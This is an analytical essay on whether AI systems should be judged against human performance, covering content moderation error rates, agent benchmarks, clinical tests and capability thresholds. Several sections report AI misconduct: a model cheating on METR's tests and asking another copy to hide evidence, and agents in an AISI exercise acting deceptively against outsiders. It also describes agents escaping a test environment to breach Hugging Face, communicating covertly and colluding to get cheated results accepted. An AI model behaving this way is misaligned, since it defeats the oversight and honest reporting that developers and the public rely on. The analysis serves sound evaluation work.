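The stated criterion of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is stricter than parity. In March 2026, the company announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems once they "consistently perform better than our current methods" and would rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). It said that in early tests AI had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and that the systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

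By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to an Axios report cited in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta said its language models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations.

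One Meta employee told the Financial Times that the models still removed harmless posts and that the rollout had too little oversight. In November, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relayed a Guardian report in which staff said the systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta denied that its moderation was dysfunctional and repeated the 13% and 10% figures.

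Both accounts could be true. Suppose people make errors in 5% of decisions in every language, while an AI makes errors in 4% of decisions in English, which accounts for 80% of all decisions, and 5.75% in other languages. The AI would make 13% fewer errors than people overall but 15% more outside English. Meta's statements give averages but not the underlying error rates, the results by language or who decided which answers were correct, so outsiders can't check whether Meta has met its own criterion. The employees' accounts are anecdotes and don't establish an error rate either.

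### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. A standard template now includes accuracy, precision and recall, and the method used to measure them. The requirement covers automated systems, so it doesn't require platforms to publish matching figures for their human moderators.

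Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports in this format, which cover the second half of 2025. Some of the platforms' own figures were:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
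| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy is almost useless as a measure here. If YouTube's three figures describe the same set of posts, about 1.1% of them violated its rules, and software that removed nothing would have been just as accurate. The figures also can't be used to rank the platforms, since each platform may have calculated its figures differently.

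The breakdowns by language are patchy. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, but X covered only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language or country.

It is also hard to tell which decisions a machine made. Platforms must send the EU a record of each moderation decision. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked none of their decisions in these records as fully automated. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions that way. Without reliable records of who or what made each decision, nobody outside the company can compare the AI's decisions with people's.

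*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by Meta employees, identifies two further gaps in the rules. They do not define what platforms should calculate accuracy from, so a platform could count a decision as correct unless a user successfully appealed it. They also do not require a target to be set in advance, so a platform can publish a poor result without missing one. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) argues that any reading of "accuracy" beyond the literal wording must fit the law's purpose, which includes monitoring how moderation interferes with fundamental rights. A figure that improves when fewer people appeal would be a poor way to monitor that interference.

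### Appeals as evidence of wrongful removal

Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, puts this at about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested through platforms' own procedures. The 30% is not the error rate for all decisions, because users choose which ones to contest.

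Agarwal and colleagues show that reversals can nonetheless set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. Let R be the number of removals that a platform reverses on appeal and ε the share of those reversals that did not correct a real mistake, for example because the user supplied new evidence. The number of wrongful removals is at least (1 − ε)R, however few people appeal. Suppose a platform makes a million removals, promises that at most 3% will be wrong, and reverses 47,000. It has broken its promise if at least 64% of the reversals corrected real mistakes.

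A low reversal count does not show that a platform makes few mistakes. Suppose an AI wrongly removes 10,000 posts in each of two languages. If users appeal 20% of the removals in one language and 2% in the other, and every appeal succeeds, the platform reverses 2,000 removals in the first and 200 in the second. The platform could also lower the count by making appeals harder to file or by rejecting more of them. If it used the same model to decide appeals, the model might repeat its mistakes.

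Appeals against removals also cannot be used to count harmful posts that stayed up. Posts removed after user reports can provide a minimum count, but many people never report the harmful posts they see, and some seek them out.

### What a count of errors leaves out

Wrongful removals and missed violations harm different people. Wrongly removing a campaigner's post silences her, while leaving up a scam can cost someone else money. If an AI makes as many errors as human moderators but more of them are wrongful removals, it shifts harm from potential victims to people whose posts broke no rule.

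People who evade moderation change their wording once a system learns to catch them, so test results on stored posts go out of date. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that language models judge posts by past language and that people must remain involved. Meta claims its new systems adapt rapidly to new code words and slang. Repeated tests on recent posts could show which claim is right, provided people and the AI judge the same posts at the same time.

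An error count also does not measure how the work affects moderators. Levi and colleagues cite a 2023 qualitative study by Ruth Spence and others on the psychological effects of repeated exposure to disturbing material. A qualitative study can document this harm but not how many moderators suffer it. The harm is a reason to accept an AI for the most graphic content even if it only equals people or does slightly worse. Some people would still be exposed, because someone has to label graphic posts to train and test the AI.

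### Parity as a minimum, with published limits

Parity is a sensible minimum when a platform replaces moderators with AI, because it stops the platform from presenting a cheaper but worse service as an improvement. But it is a weak requirement where human moderation is poor. If a platform has too few moderators who read Arabic, an AI could match their results and still leave most Arabic hate speech online. Parity also sets no standard for an AI that starts scanning posts no person ever reviewed.

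Published limits for each language and type of harm would cover both cases. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms declare such targets in advance. They acknowledge that a platform could choose an easy target, and suggest requiring platforms to publish the targets they use internally. It seems safer for a regulator to set at least the outer limits, since a platform can also change its internal targets. The limits should cover wrongful removals per million posts and the share of views that go to violating content, because neither can be predicted from the accuracy of individual decisions without knowing the mix of posts.

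Such limits are harder to check in small languages, especially for missed violations. If experts find no mistakes in a random sample of 60 removals, the rule of three puts the share of wrongful removals below about 5%. But if 0.1% of posts violate the policy, reviewers would need to check about 100,000 random posts to find 100 violations. Dobi and colleagues reduce this work by sampling more heavily from posts that many people saw or that software rates as risky, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling.

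## General-purpose agents: what could be compared with a human worker

AI content moderators can be compared with the people they replace because both judge the same posts. An agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser or an email account, has no obvious human counterpart. The same agent may book travel and rewrite payment software, and few people do both jobs. A good result on one task is also weak evidence of how well the agent will do the next.

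Evaluators also lack an agreed way to count how much an agent has done. They can divide a radiologist's errors by images read and an airline's accidents by flights, but they could divide an agent's errors by actions, tasks or hours. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, counted the turns, or rounds of work, that three models took on the same kind of office task. GPT-6 Astra averaged 24 turns per task, GPT-5.6 Sol 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 60. If each made one serious error per 10,000 turns, they would look equally safe per turn, but they would make 2.4, 4.5 and 6 serious errors per 1,000 tasks. A developer could also lower its agent's error rate per turn by adding harmless steps.

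Records of harm caused by human workers are no better. A company may know that it dismissed an accountant for fraud, but it probably doesn't know how many honest payments its accountants made for each fraudulent one.

Some comparisons are still possible if evaluators separate competence (whether the agent's work is as good as a person's) from conduct (whether the agent stays within the authority it has been given). An employer would dismiss a bookkeeper who read her colleagues' medical files, even if she balanced the accounts perfectly. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) makes a similar distinction between a model's capabilities (what it can do if it tries) and its propensities (what it tends to do).

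### GDPval's comparison with professionals

The broadest comparison of competence is GDPval, a test that OpenAI built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks and bases its main results on 220 of them. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The 220 tasks took professionals an average of 404 minutes each. Other professionals in the same occupation then ranked the human's and the AI's work without being told which was which.

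In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, GPT-5.5 did so in 84.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 80.3%.

These scores count ties as successes, so an agent exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50% if there were any ties. If graders called 20% of comparisons ties, for example, it would win 40% and score 60%. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of comparisons, so it won more often than it lost unless about 70% or more were ties. The professionals were also a fairly strong comparator, with an average of 14 years' experience. The best agents therefore seem to have reached parity on tasks of this kind.

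But GDPval's tasks leave out much of what makes office work difficult. The agent gets full instructions and submits its work once. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that need extensive unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. When they cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. Models did best on tasks that take people less than two hours. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* compares GDPval with two other tests and judges it the closest of the three to being too easy. One of the others consists of multimedia projects that take people several days. The top scores on it were below 5% when the article appeared, though newer models may do better.

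GDPval can't establish parity in any one occupation either. The main set has only five tasks per occupation, so an agent that matched or beat the professional on all five could have a true rate of doing so as low as 55%. The comparison was also not perfectly blind, because graders may have recognised a model's style, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

More recent results don't always include a comparison with people. The table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) uses a version of GDPval that rates models against one another, as chess players are rated. GPT-5.6 Sol has 1,748 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,494. By the usual formula for such ratings, graders would prefer Sol's work to GPT-5.5's about 81% of the time. These ratings help in choosing between the two models, but they don't measure either model against a professional.

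### How bad the failures are

Patwardhan and colleagues also asked professionals to rate a sample of the work on which GPT-5 had lost.

| Rating | Meaning | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong, such as recommending fraud | 3% |
| Bad | Unfit for use but not dangerous | 26% |
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, but the professional's work was better | 48% |
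| Model better | The second grader disagreed with the first | 23% |

GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so up to 1.8% of its work, or one task in 55, was catastrophic by this measure. GPT-5.5 loses much less often. If 3% of its losses were also catastrophic, the figure would be about one task in 220, or roughly one catastrophe a year at one task per working day. This assumption is untested, and a better model's remaining failures could be milder or more severe.

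GDPval supports a claim about the quality of work but not about severe harm, because the researchers rated the severity of errors only in the AI's losing work. A professional who recommended fraud once a year would probably lose her job, but the professionals in the test may have made dangerous mistakes too. Graders already spend over an hour on each comparison, so they could rate the severity of errors in both pieces of work, still without knowing who produced them, with little extra effort.

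### METR's time horizons

METR (2026), a non-profit research group, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Its test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The test estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs.

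A model with an 11-hour time horizon fails half the tasks that take a person 11 hours, and an employer who needs 99% reliability would have to give it much shorter tasks. The horizon is not a parity score, because testing for parity would also require knowing how often people fail the same tasks.

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. One example was obtaining the expected answer instead of working it out. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts. The last column of the table applies a hypothetical criterion that an agent must complete a 40-hour task in half of its attempts.

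| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Fails |
| Nothing, because METR discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Unclear |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Passes |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The discarded attempts included all the data on several long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

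An evaluator deciding whether to deploy an agent should count cheating as failure, as METR normally does, because an agent that cheats on a task has not shown that it can do it. But the resulting score does not separate tasks the agent could not do from tasks it could have done honestly, so the evaluator should report how often the agent cheated alongside the horizon. METR adds that the prompt and the wording of a task can affect this rate, so a result under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

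### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions that agents directed at real people and organisations in ten of these runs. Some involved deception. AISI has found no resulting harm, partly because a person outside the institute recognised and blocked the most serious attempt.

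| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 (8%) |

The overall rate of 8% does not describe any individual model. The five models other than GPT-5.6 Sol had about nine runs each, too few to show that any of them behaves better than it does. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents used what an earlier one had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so counting them as separate incidents would exaggerate how often agents start to misbehave.

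AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive. It allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The faulty instructions do not fully explain the behaviour, because agents did the same in some runs with correct instructions. AISI warns that it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents treated the situation as fictional.

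In the same month, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers OpenAI's account of the breach and two outside ones. One of the outside accounts, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents took part in unsanctioned communication between 7 and 13 July, although they ran in separate environments. Agents also spent days working together on ways to make the test accept cheated results.

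### Looking for a human rate

Neither incident has a clear human rate to compare it with. The Hugging Face breach could count as one event in a week, or as misconduct by many of 1,200 workers. AISI's figures have a clear denominator, but the institute gives no rate for people doing the same exercise.

Criminal convictions and dismissals would make a poor baseline. They include only people who were caught, and those people had different jobs, opportunities and reasons to break the rules.

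A better experiment would give security professionals the same exercise as AISI's agents, with the same tools and instructions, including the faulty ones, and record how many exceeded their authority. If none of 40 participants did, the true rate could still be as high as 7.5% by the rule of three, close to the agents' overall 8%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take 300 people. Participants should face the usual professional consequences for misconduct, because fear of them is part of normal working conditions. But people who know that researchers are watching may behave unusually well.

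Asking people and models what they would do takes far fewer resources but does not answer the question. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a test question in which the model is a babysitter choosing between exposing a child to a potentially lethal situation and keeping the child safe. Nearly every person and model would presumably choose the latter, so a finding of parity would mean very little.

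Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mainly object that an agent at work faces a different situation from a model answering a question. In one of their examples, a model reads in a questionnaire that its developer will replace it tomorrow, and must say whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent inside the company would have to infer the same facts from an email buried among lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and nobody would offer it two options. It could also act through its tools instead of only describing an action. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and accept that answers might still predict behaviour. Psychologists check whether people who give extraverted answers on a questionnaire also act that way, and evaluators would need to check agents the same way.

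### What happens at scale

Deploying an agent with the same error rate as people could still change the amount of harm. Suppose both make one serious error per 10,000 consequential actions, such as sending a payment or deleting a file. A worker who takes 50 such actions a day makes one serious error every 200 working days. A thousand copies of an agent, each taking 5,000 such actions a day, make 500 serious errors a day.

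But it would take 100,000 workers to perform the same five million actions, and they would also make 500 serious errors a day. If the agents replace those workers, the number of errors stays the same. If the agents do work that nobody did before, all 500 errors are additional, and the company has to show that the extra work is worth the harm, which it can't do by showing parity per action.

Replacing workers with copies of one agent also makes errors more likely to occur together, as they do when hospitals share a model. An instruction that would mislead only a few hundred of the 100,000 workers could mislead all 1,000 copies within minutes.

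To reduce the total to one serious error a day, the agents would need a rate of one in five million. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 15 million actions without a serious error. The agents would complete that many in three days, but somebody would have to establish that none of the actions caused serious harm. The actions would also be far from independent trials, because copies of one model would perform them under similar conditions.

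### "A person could have made the same mistake"

The fact that a person could have made the same error is a reason to accept an agent only if the agent's error would do no more damage than the person's. The damage depends on the safeguards around each of them. A company defending an agent's error can still fairly make this comparison in reply to anyone who demands perfection.

Employers check people before trusting them. The professionals who supplied GDPval's tasks had at least four years' experience and had passed an interview, a background check and a quiz. GDPval compares the quality of their work with an AI's, but a model that scores well on it has not passed anything like a background check.

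Limited access and speed restrict the damage one worker can do. Suppose a clerk can't recognise a certain kind of forged invoice. She pays at most 40 invoices a day, each for no more than $1,000, and a colleague reviews the payments every evening. If criminals flood the company with forgeries, it can lose up to $40,000 before the review. An agent with the same weakness and the same limit per invoice, but able to pay 4,000 a day, could lose $4 million. To keep the possible loss at $40,000, the company would have to review the agent's payments about every five minutes of an eight-hour day, or stop the agent after 40 payments.

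Liability and dismissal deter people from misconduct, and dismissal also removes those who commit it. There is little reason to assume that the threat of withdrawal deters an agent. Withdrawing a model removes every copy at once, which is more thorough than dismissing one employee, but a company that depends on 1,000 copies may be reluctant to do it. The company can be held liable for its agents, as it can for its staff, so it still has a reason to supervise them.

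Safeguards designed for people can also stop agents, and they stopped the most serious attempt in AISI's exercise. But AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, three days before AISI's security monitoring raised an alert.

### Whether agents are easier to supervise

Defenders of agents could reply that companies can log, test and correct agents more fully than they can human workers. After the alert, AISI stopped every run within an hour, then reviewed all 122 with software and specialists. Few employers could reconstruct several days of an employee's work in such detail. Investigators can also run the same model repeatedly in similar situations to learn how often it misbehaves and whether a correction worked, which is impossible with a person.

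This advantage only helps if someone uses it in time. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). AISI's monitoring was not designed to follow the exercise in real time, and the institute is now checking past tests for similar behaviour it may have overlooked.

Outsiders also depend on the developer for access. OpenAI (2026) brought in METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to assess its agents' behaviour. A thorough independent investigation would need complete transcripts, staff interviews, a way to search the training data, and permission to run the models, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A company that deploys someone else's model may have only its own transcripts.

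Good records can still mislead if an agent hides what it does. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, because this suggests that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. But METR would be more concerned if future models showed much less misconduct, since they might have learned to evade detection. Evaluators can partly check for this by planting known violations in the logs and measuring how many the monitoring finds.

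Better supervision can justify deploying an agent even if no one has shown that it behaves as well as a person. Where no human rate of unauthorised actions exists, setting an absolute limit on them seems more honest than claiming parity.

### Agent tasks that could support a parity test

A real parity test is possible where people already do the same narrow task thousands of times and someone can later establish which decisions were wrong. The agent's authority must also be narrow enough for the evaluator to list everything it could do. Prescription renewal fits much of this description, although Utah has cited no rate of serious error for ordinary renewals. Other tasks may be easier to test.

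| Task | What to count | How to find errors | Limit on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying invoices that match an order | Invoices | Audits and suppliers' complaints | Known accounts only, up to a set amount |
| Deciding refunds under a fixed policy | Requests | Reviewers who can't see who decided | A daily cap on refunds |
| Updating standard software components | Updates | Automated tests and later faults | A person releases each update |

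A company could randomly assign suitable invoices to its staff or to the agent, with both using the usual systems. Auditors would check the payments without knowing which group had made them. Suppose staff pay 0.4% of invoices wrongly and the company sets a non-inferiority margin of 0.2 percentage points. If the agent is as accurate as the staff, the test needs about 21,000 invoices in each group to give it a 90% chance of passing. A large company might process that many in a few months. Invoices that the agent refers to a person should stay in its group, because otherwise it could improve its score by handing over the difficult ones.

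That test would measure the agent's competence well but its conduct poorly. If the agent made no unauthorised payments in 21,000 invoices, the true rate could still be one in 7,000. At that rate, an agent that pays 5,000 invoices a day would make an unauthorised payment about every day and a half. The company should therefore have its payment system reject any transfer to an unknown account, whoever requests it, and should repeat the test before giving the agent wider access.

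## Setting criteria for systems that exceed human ability

An agent that pays invoices slightly more accurately than the staff would pass a parity test, even if its developer could have made it a hundred times more accurate. Such a lenient test is harder to defend when errors kill people. Suppose people doing a dangerous job cause 100 deaths a year and a company could build a system that causes one. A human-parity criterion would also let the company sell a cheaper version that causes 99. If the safer version costs $10 million a year more to run, preventing each of the 98 additional deaths would cost about $102,000, far less than governments often spend to prevent a death. Requiring the system to be twice as safe as people would still permit 50 deaths a year.

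Parity also fails as an acceptance criterion when no person can do the task. Eye doctors can't look at a photograph of a retina and estimate the patient's chance of a heart attack in the next five years. Software that did slightly better than guessing would outperform them, but its predictions might still be too inaccurate to guide treatment.

Some systems are dangerous because they work well. AISI built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take human experts about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. Counting mistakes would capture the four failures, but defenders should worry about the six successes, especially as a criminal could run a thousand copies at once. Parity with one human hacker isn't reassuring either, because skilled hackers are scarce,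 work slowly and risk prison. In Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI cautions that its evidence doesn't show how such models would perform against defended business networks.

### When the answer key is less accurate than the system

Human judges may be unable to recognise that a system is better than they are. Suppose a panel of doctors supplies the reference standard for a diagnostic test and is wrong in 5% of cases. A clinician makes all the panel's errors and is wrong in another 1%.

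| | Score against the panel | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI that makes no errors | 95% | 100% |
| Clinician | 99% | 94% |
| AI that copies the panel | 100% | 95% |

The perfect AI scores four points below the clinician, although it makes 60 fewer errors per 1,000 cases. Its developer could raise its score by training it to repeat the panel's mistakes.

One remedy is to re-examine the cases on which the AI and the panel disagree, which would be 50 in every 1,000. If the experts could recognise the right answer when they saw it, they would correct the answer key, and the clinician's score would fall to 94%. But if the right answer still looked wrong to them, they would leave the key unchanged.

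A statistical method can sometimes show that a model is better than people even when the correct answers are unknown. The method in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) uses two observable quantities: how often people agree with one another and how often the model agrees with their majority.

How often people agree puts an upper limit on their average accuracy, because two people who are both right must give the same answer. If each is right with probability p, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, they agree at least p² of the time, so their average accuracy is at most the square root of their average agreement. The model's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the majority, provided that when the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to make the same mistake.

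Suppose three doctors judge the same cases and each pair agrees on 80% of them. The average agreement across all nine pairings, including each doctor's perfect agreement with herself, is 86.7%. The square root of that is 93.1%, so a model that matches the majority in 95% of cases is more accurate than the average doctor. With 10,000 cases, the paper's formula gives about 91% confidence in that conclusion. Xu and colleagues applied the method to two language tasks and found that some models had probably surpassed the average person who labelled the data.

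The method depends heavily on the condition about shared mistakes. The clinician in the table doesn't meet it, so her 99% agreement overstates her accuracy by five points. A model trained on doctors' decisions may not meet it for the same reason, and an evaluator can't check this without knowing some of the correct answers. Many superior systems would also fail the test. If doctors agree with each other 98% of the time, their accuracy is at most about 99%, and the perfect AI, which scores 95%, would not qualify.

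### Tasks on which AI already outperforms people

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them, while answers that physicians wrote unaided scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored those of physicians. OpenAI acknowledged that physicians don't normally answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot, which puts them at a disadvantage.

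HealthBench Professional, a 2026 test of clinicians' work, has a stronger baseline. Physicians with relevant specialist expertise wrote the human answers, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Wizwand's score-tracking page, *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, lists 43.7 for the physicians and 59 for ChatGPT for Clinicians. However, a language model graded the physicians' answers and may favour the way language models write.

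Real patients' records provide better evidence. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) compared AI with physicians on randomly selected emergency patients in Boston at three points: triage, the first evaluation by a physician, and admission. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) reports that the AI, using only the electronic records available at the time, outperformed two experienced physicians. Narang's *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* identifies the model as o1-preview, which was already old when *Science* published the study in April 2026 under a title that omits the word "superhuman". One commentator quoted by Medical Brief warned that the study does not show AI is safe for routine clinical use.

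Some difficult mathematics tests also no longer distinguish between the best models. Leading models now score close to 100% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students.

People still do better at some parts of these jobs. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* notes that current systems still have difficulty interpreting images and assessing patients at the bedside. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model has weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement, and makes mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. Employers may therefore still need people to do a job even when a system surpasses human performance on a test.

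### Outcomes, absolute limits and the best available system

The most direct replacement for a human judge is an outcome. A biopsy shows whether a patient has cancer, and a proof-checking program can verify every step of a mathematical proof, though a person must still confirm that the theorem is the intended one. This method requires outcomes that people can observe soon enough and often enough. Outcomes can also mislead if people act on the system's output. If an AI correctly predicts 100 heart attacks and doctors prevent 60 of them, a simple follow-up would count those 60 predictions as false alarms. A randomised trial avoids this problem by comparing heart attacks between patients whose doctors use the AI and patients whose doctors don't.

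Once regulators have set an absolute limit on risk, they can apply it without comparing the system to humans, although aviation's limit originally came from the accident record of human-piloted aircraft. A limit can still be too lenient. If the regulator in the opening example allowed 99 deaths, the company could again sell the worse version.

British safety regulation has a partial solution. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive treats a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of death as the most an industry should normally impose on a member of the public, and one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must reduce the risk further unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If five million people are exposed to the system that causes 99 deaths, each faces a risk of about one in 50,000, which is between the limits.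 The company would have to buy the safer version, because it couldn't plausibly call $102,000 per prevented death grossly disproportionate. This rule works only if the regulator knows that a safer version exists and roughly what it costs.

Comparing a new system with the best one available helps to supply that knowledge. Under this criterion, once one company sells the system that causes a single death, its rivals can no longer sell one that causes 99. The comparison can also prevent poor purchases. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all general-purpose models, did better than two specialist medical tools in a comparison by researchers at NYU Langone. A hospital that compared a specialist tool only with its doctors would not discover this. EMARKETER cautions that the general models' training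 data include medical exams and that OpenAI created one of the tests.

Requiring AI systems to match the best one available has no effect until somebody builds a good system, and it may then protect that system's developer from competition. A clinic that can't afford the best system might have to go without any. Regulators could allow a less accurate system in such clinics if it is clearly better than the care patients would otherwise get.

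### Added risk over existing tools

For dangerous abilities, comparing new models with existing ones can loosen the standard over time. If a rule allows the release of any model that makes attackers at most 10% more effective than existing models do, then after ten releases, each just within the limit, attackers could be 2.6 times as effective as they were at the start. Also, if three companies release equally dangerous models, each could truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little, even though the three models together create the whole risk.

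Added risk still helps answer the narrower question of whether withholding a particular model would prevent harm. This requires comparing the model with something attackers can use. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz warns that a developer could withhold a dangerous model and then cite it as the reason a weaker public model needs no extra precautions. He doesn't think Anthropic did this, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 framed its overall conclusion as a comparison with the company's most capable model.

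A relative judgement is also only as good as the earlier judgement it relies on. In July 2026 Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low, partly because the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated very low. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". If the rating of Fable 5 was too optimistic, the same error carried over to the rating of Opus 5.

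Developers can also publish a model's absolute risk. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz's review of Anthropic's revised safety policy, explains that the company's regular risk reports should cover models that pose a serious risk but add little to what rivals' models already make possible.

### Capability thresholds in practice

A capability threshold is an ability that would require stronger safeguards if a model had it, so the developer tests for it. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks is called Critical. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

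| Threshold | What the model can do | Verdict in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | GPT-6 Astra meets it |
| CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as meeting it |
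| CB-2 | Replace the world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind | Mythos 5.1 does not meet it |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company reached its verdict. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model's training data included some of the answers. It therefore built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. The threshold requires success against "many" systems, so the published examples alone don't prove that Astra meets it, but caution was sensible.

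In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability. It had acted before it was sure. This approach puts the burden of proof in the right place, as a non-inferiority test does, because weak evidence leads to more precautions instead of fewer.

OpenAI released Astra even though it met the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI restricted its most advanced cyber abilities and decided that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, so the acceptance criterion became the quality of the safeguards. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker who made 20 would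 have an 83% chance of at least one success. Other filters and account monitoring should lower that chance considerably, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that they may also stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is a difficult human comparison. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test, well above the experts' average of 0.221. Yet no expert who tested the model for Anthropic rated its help as equal to a world-leading specialist's. Two of the three chemistry experts compared its help to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it zero out of four.

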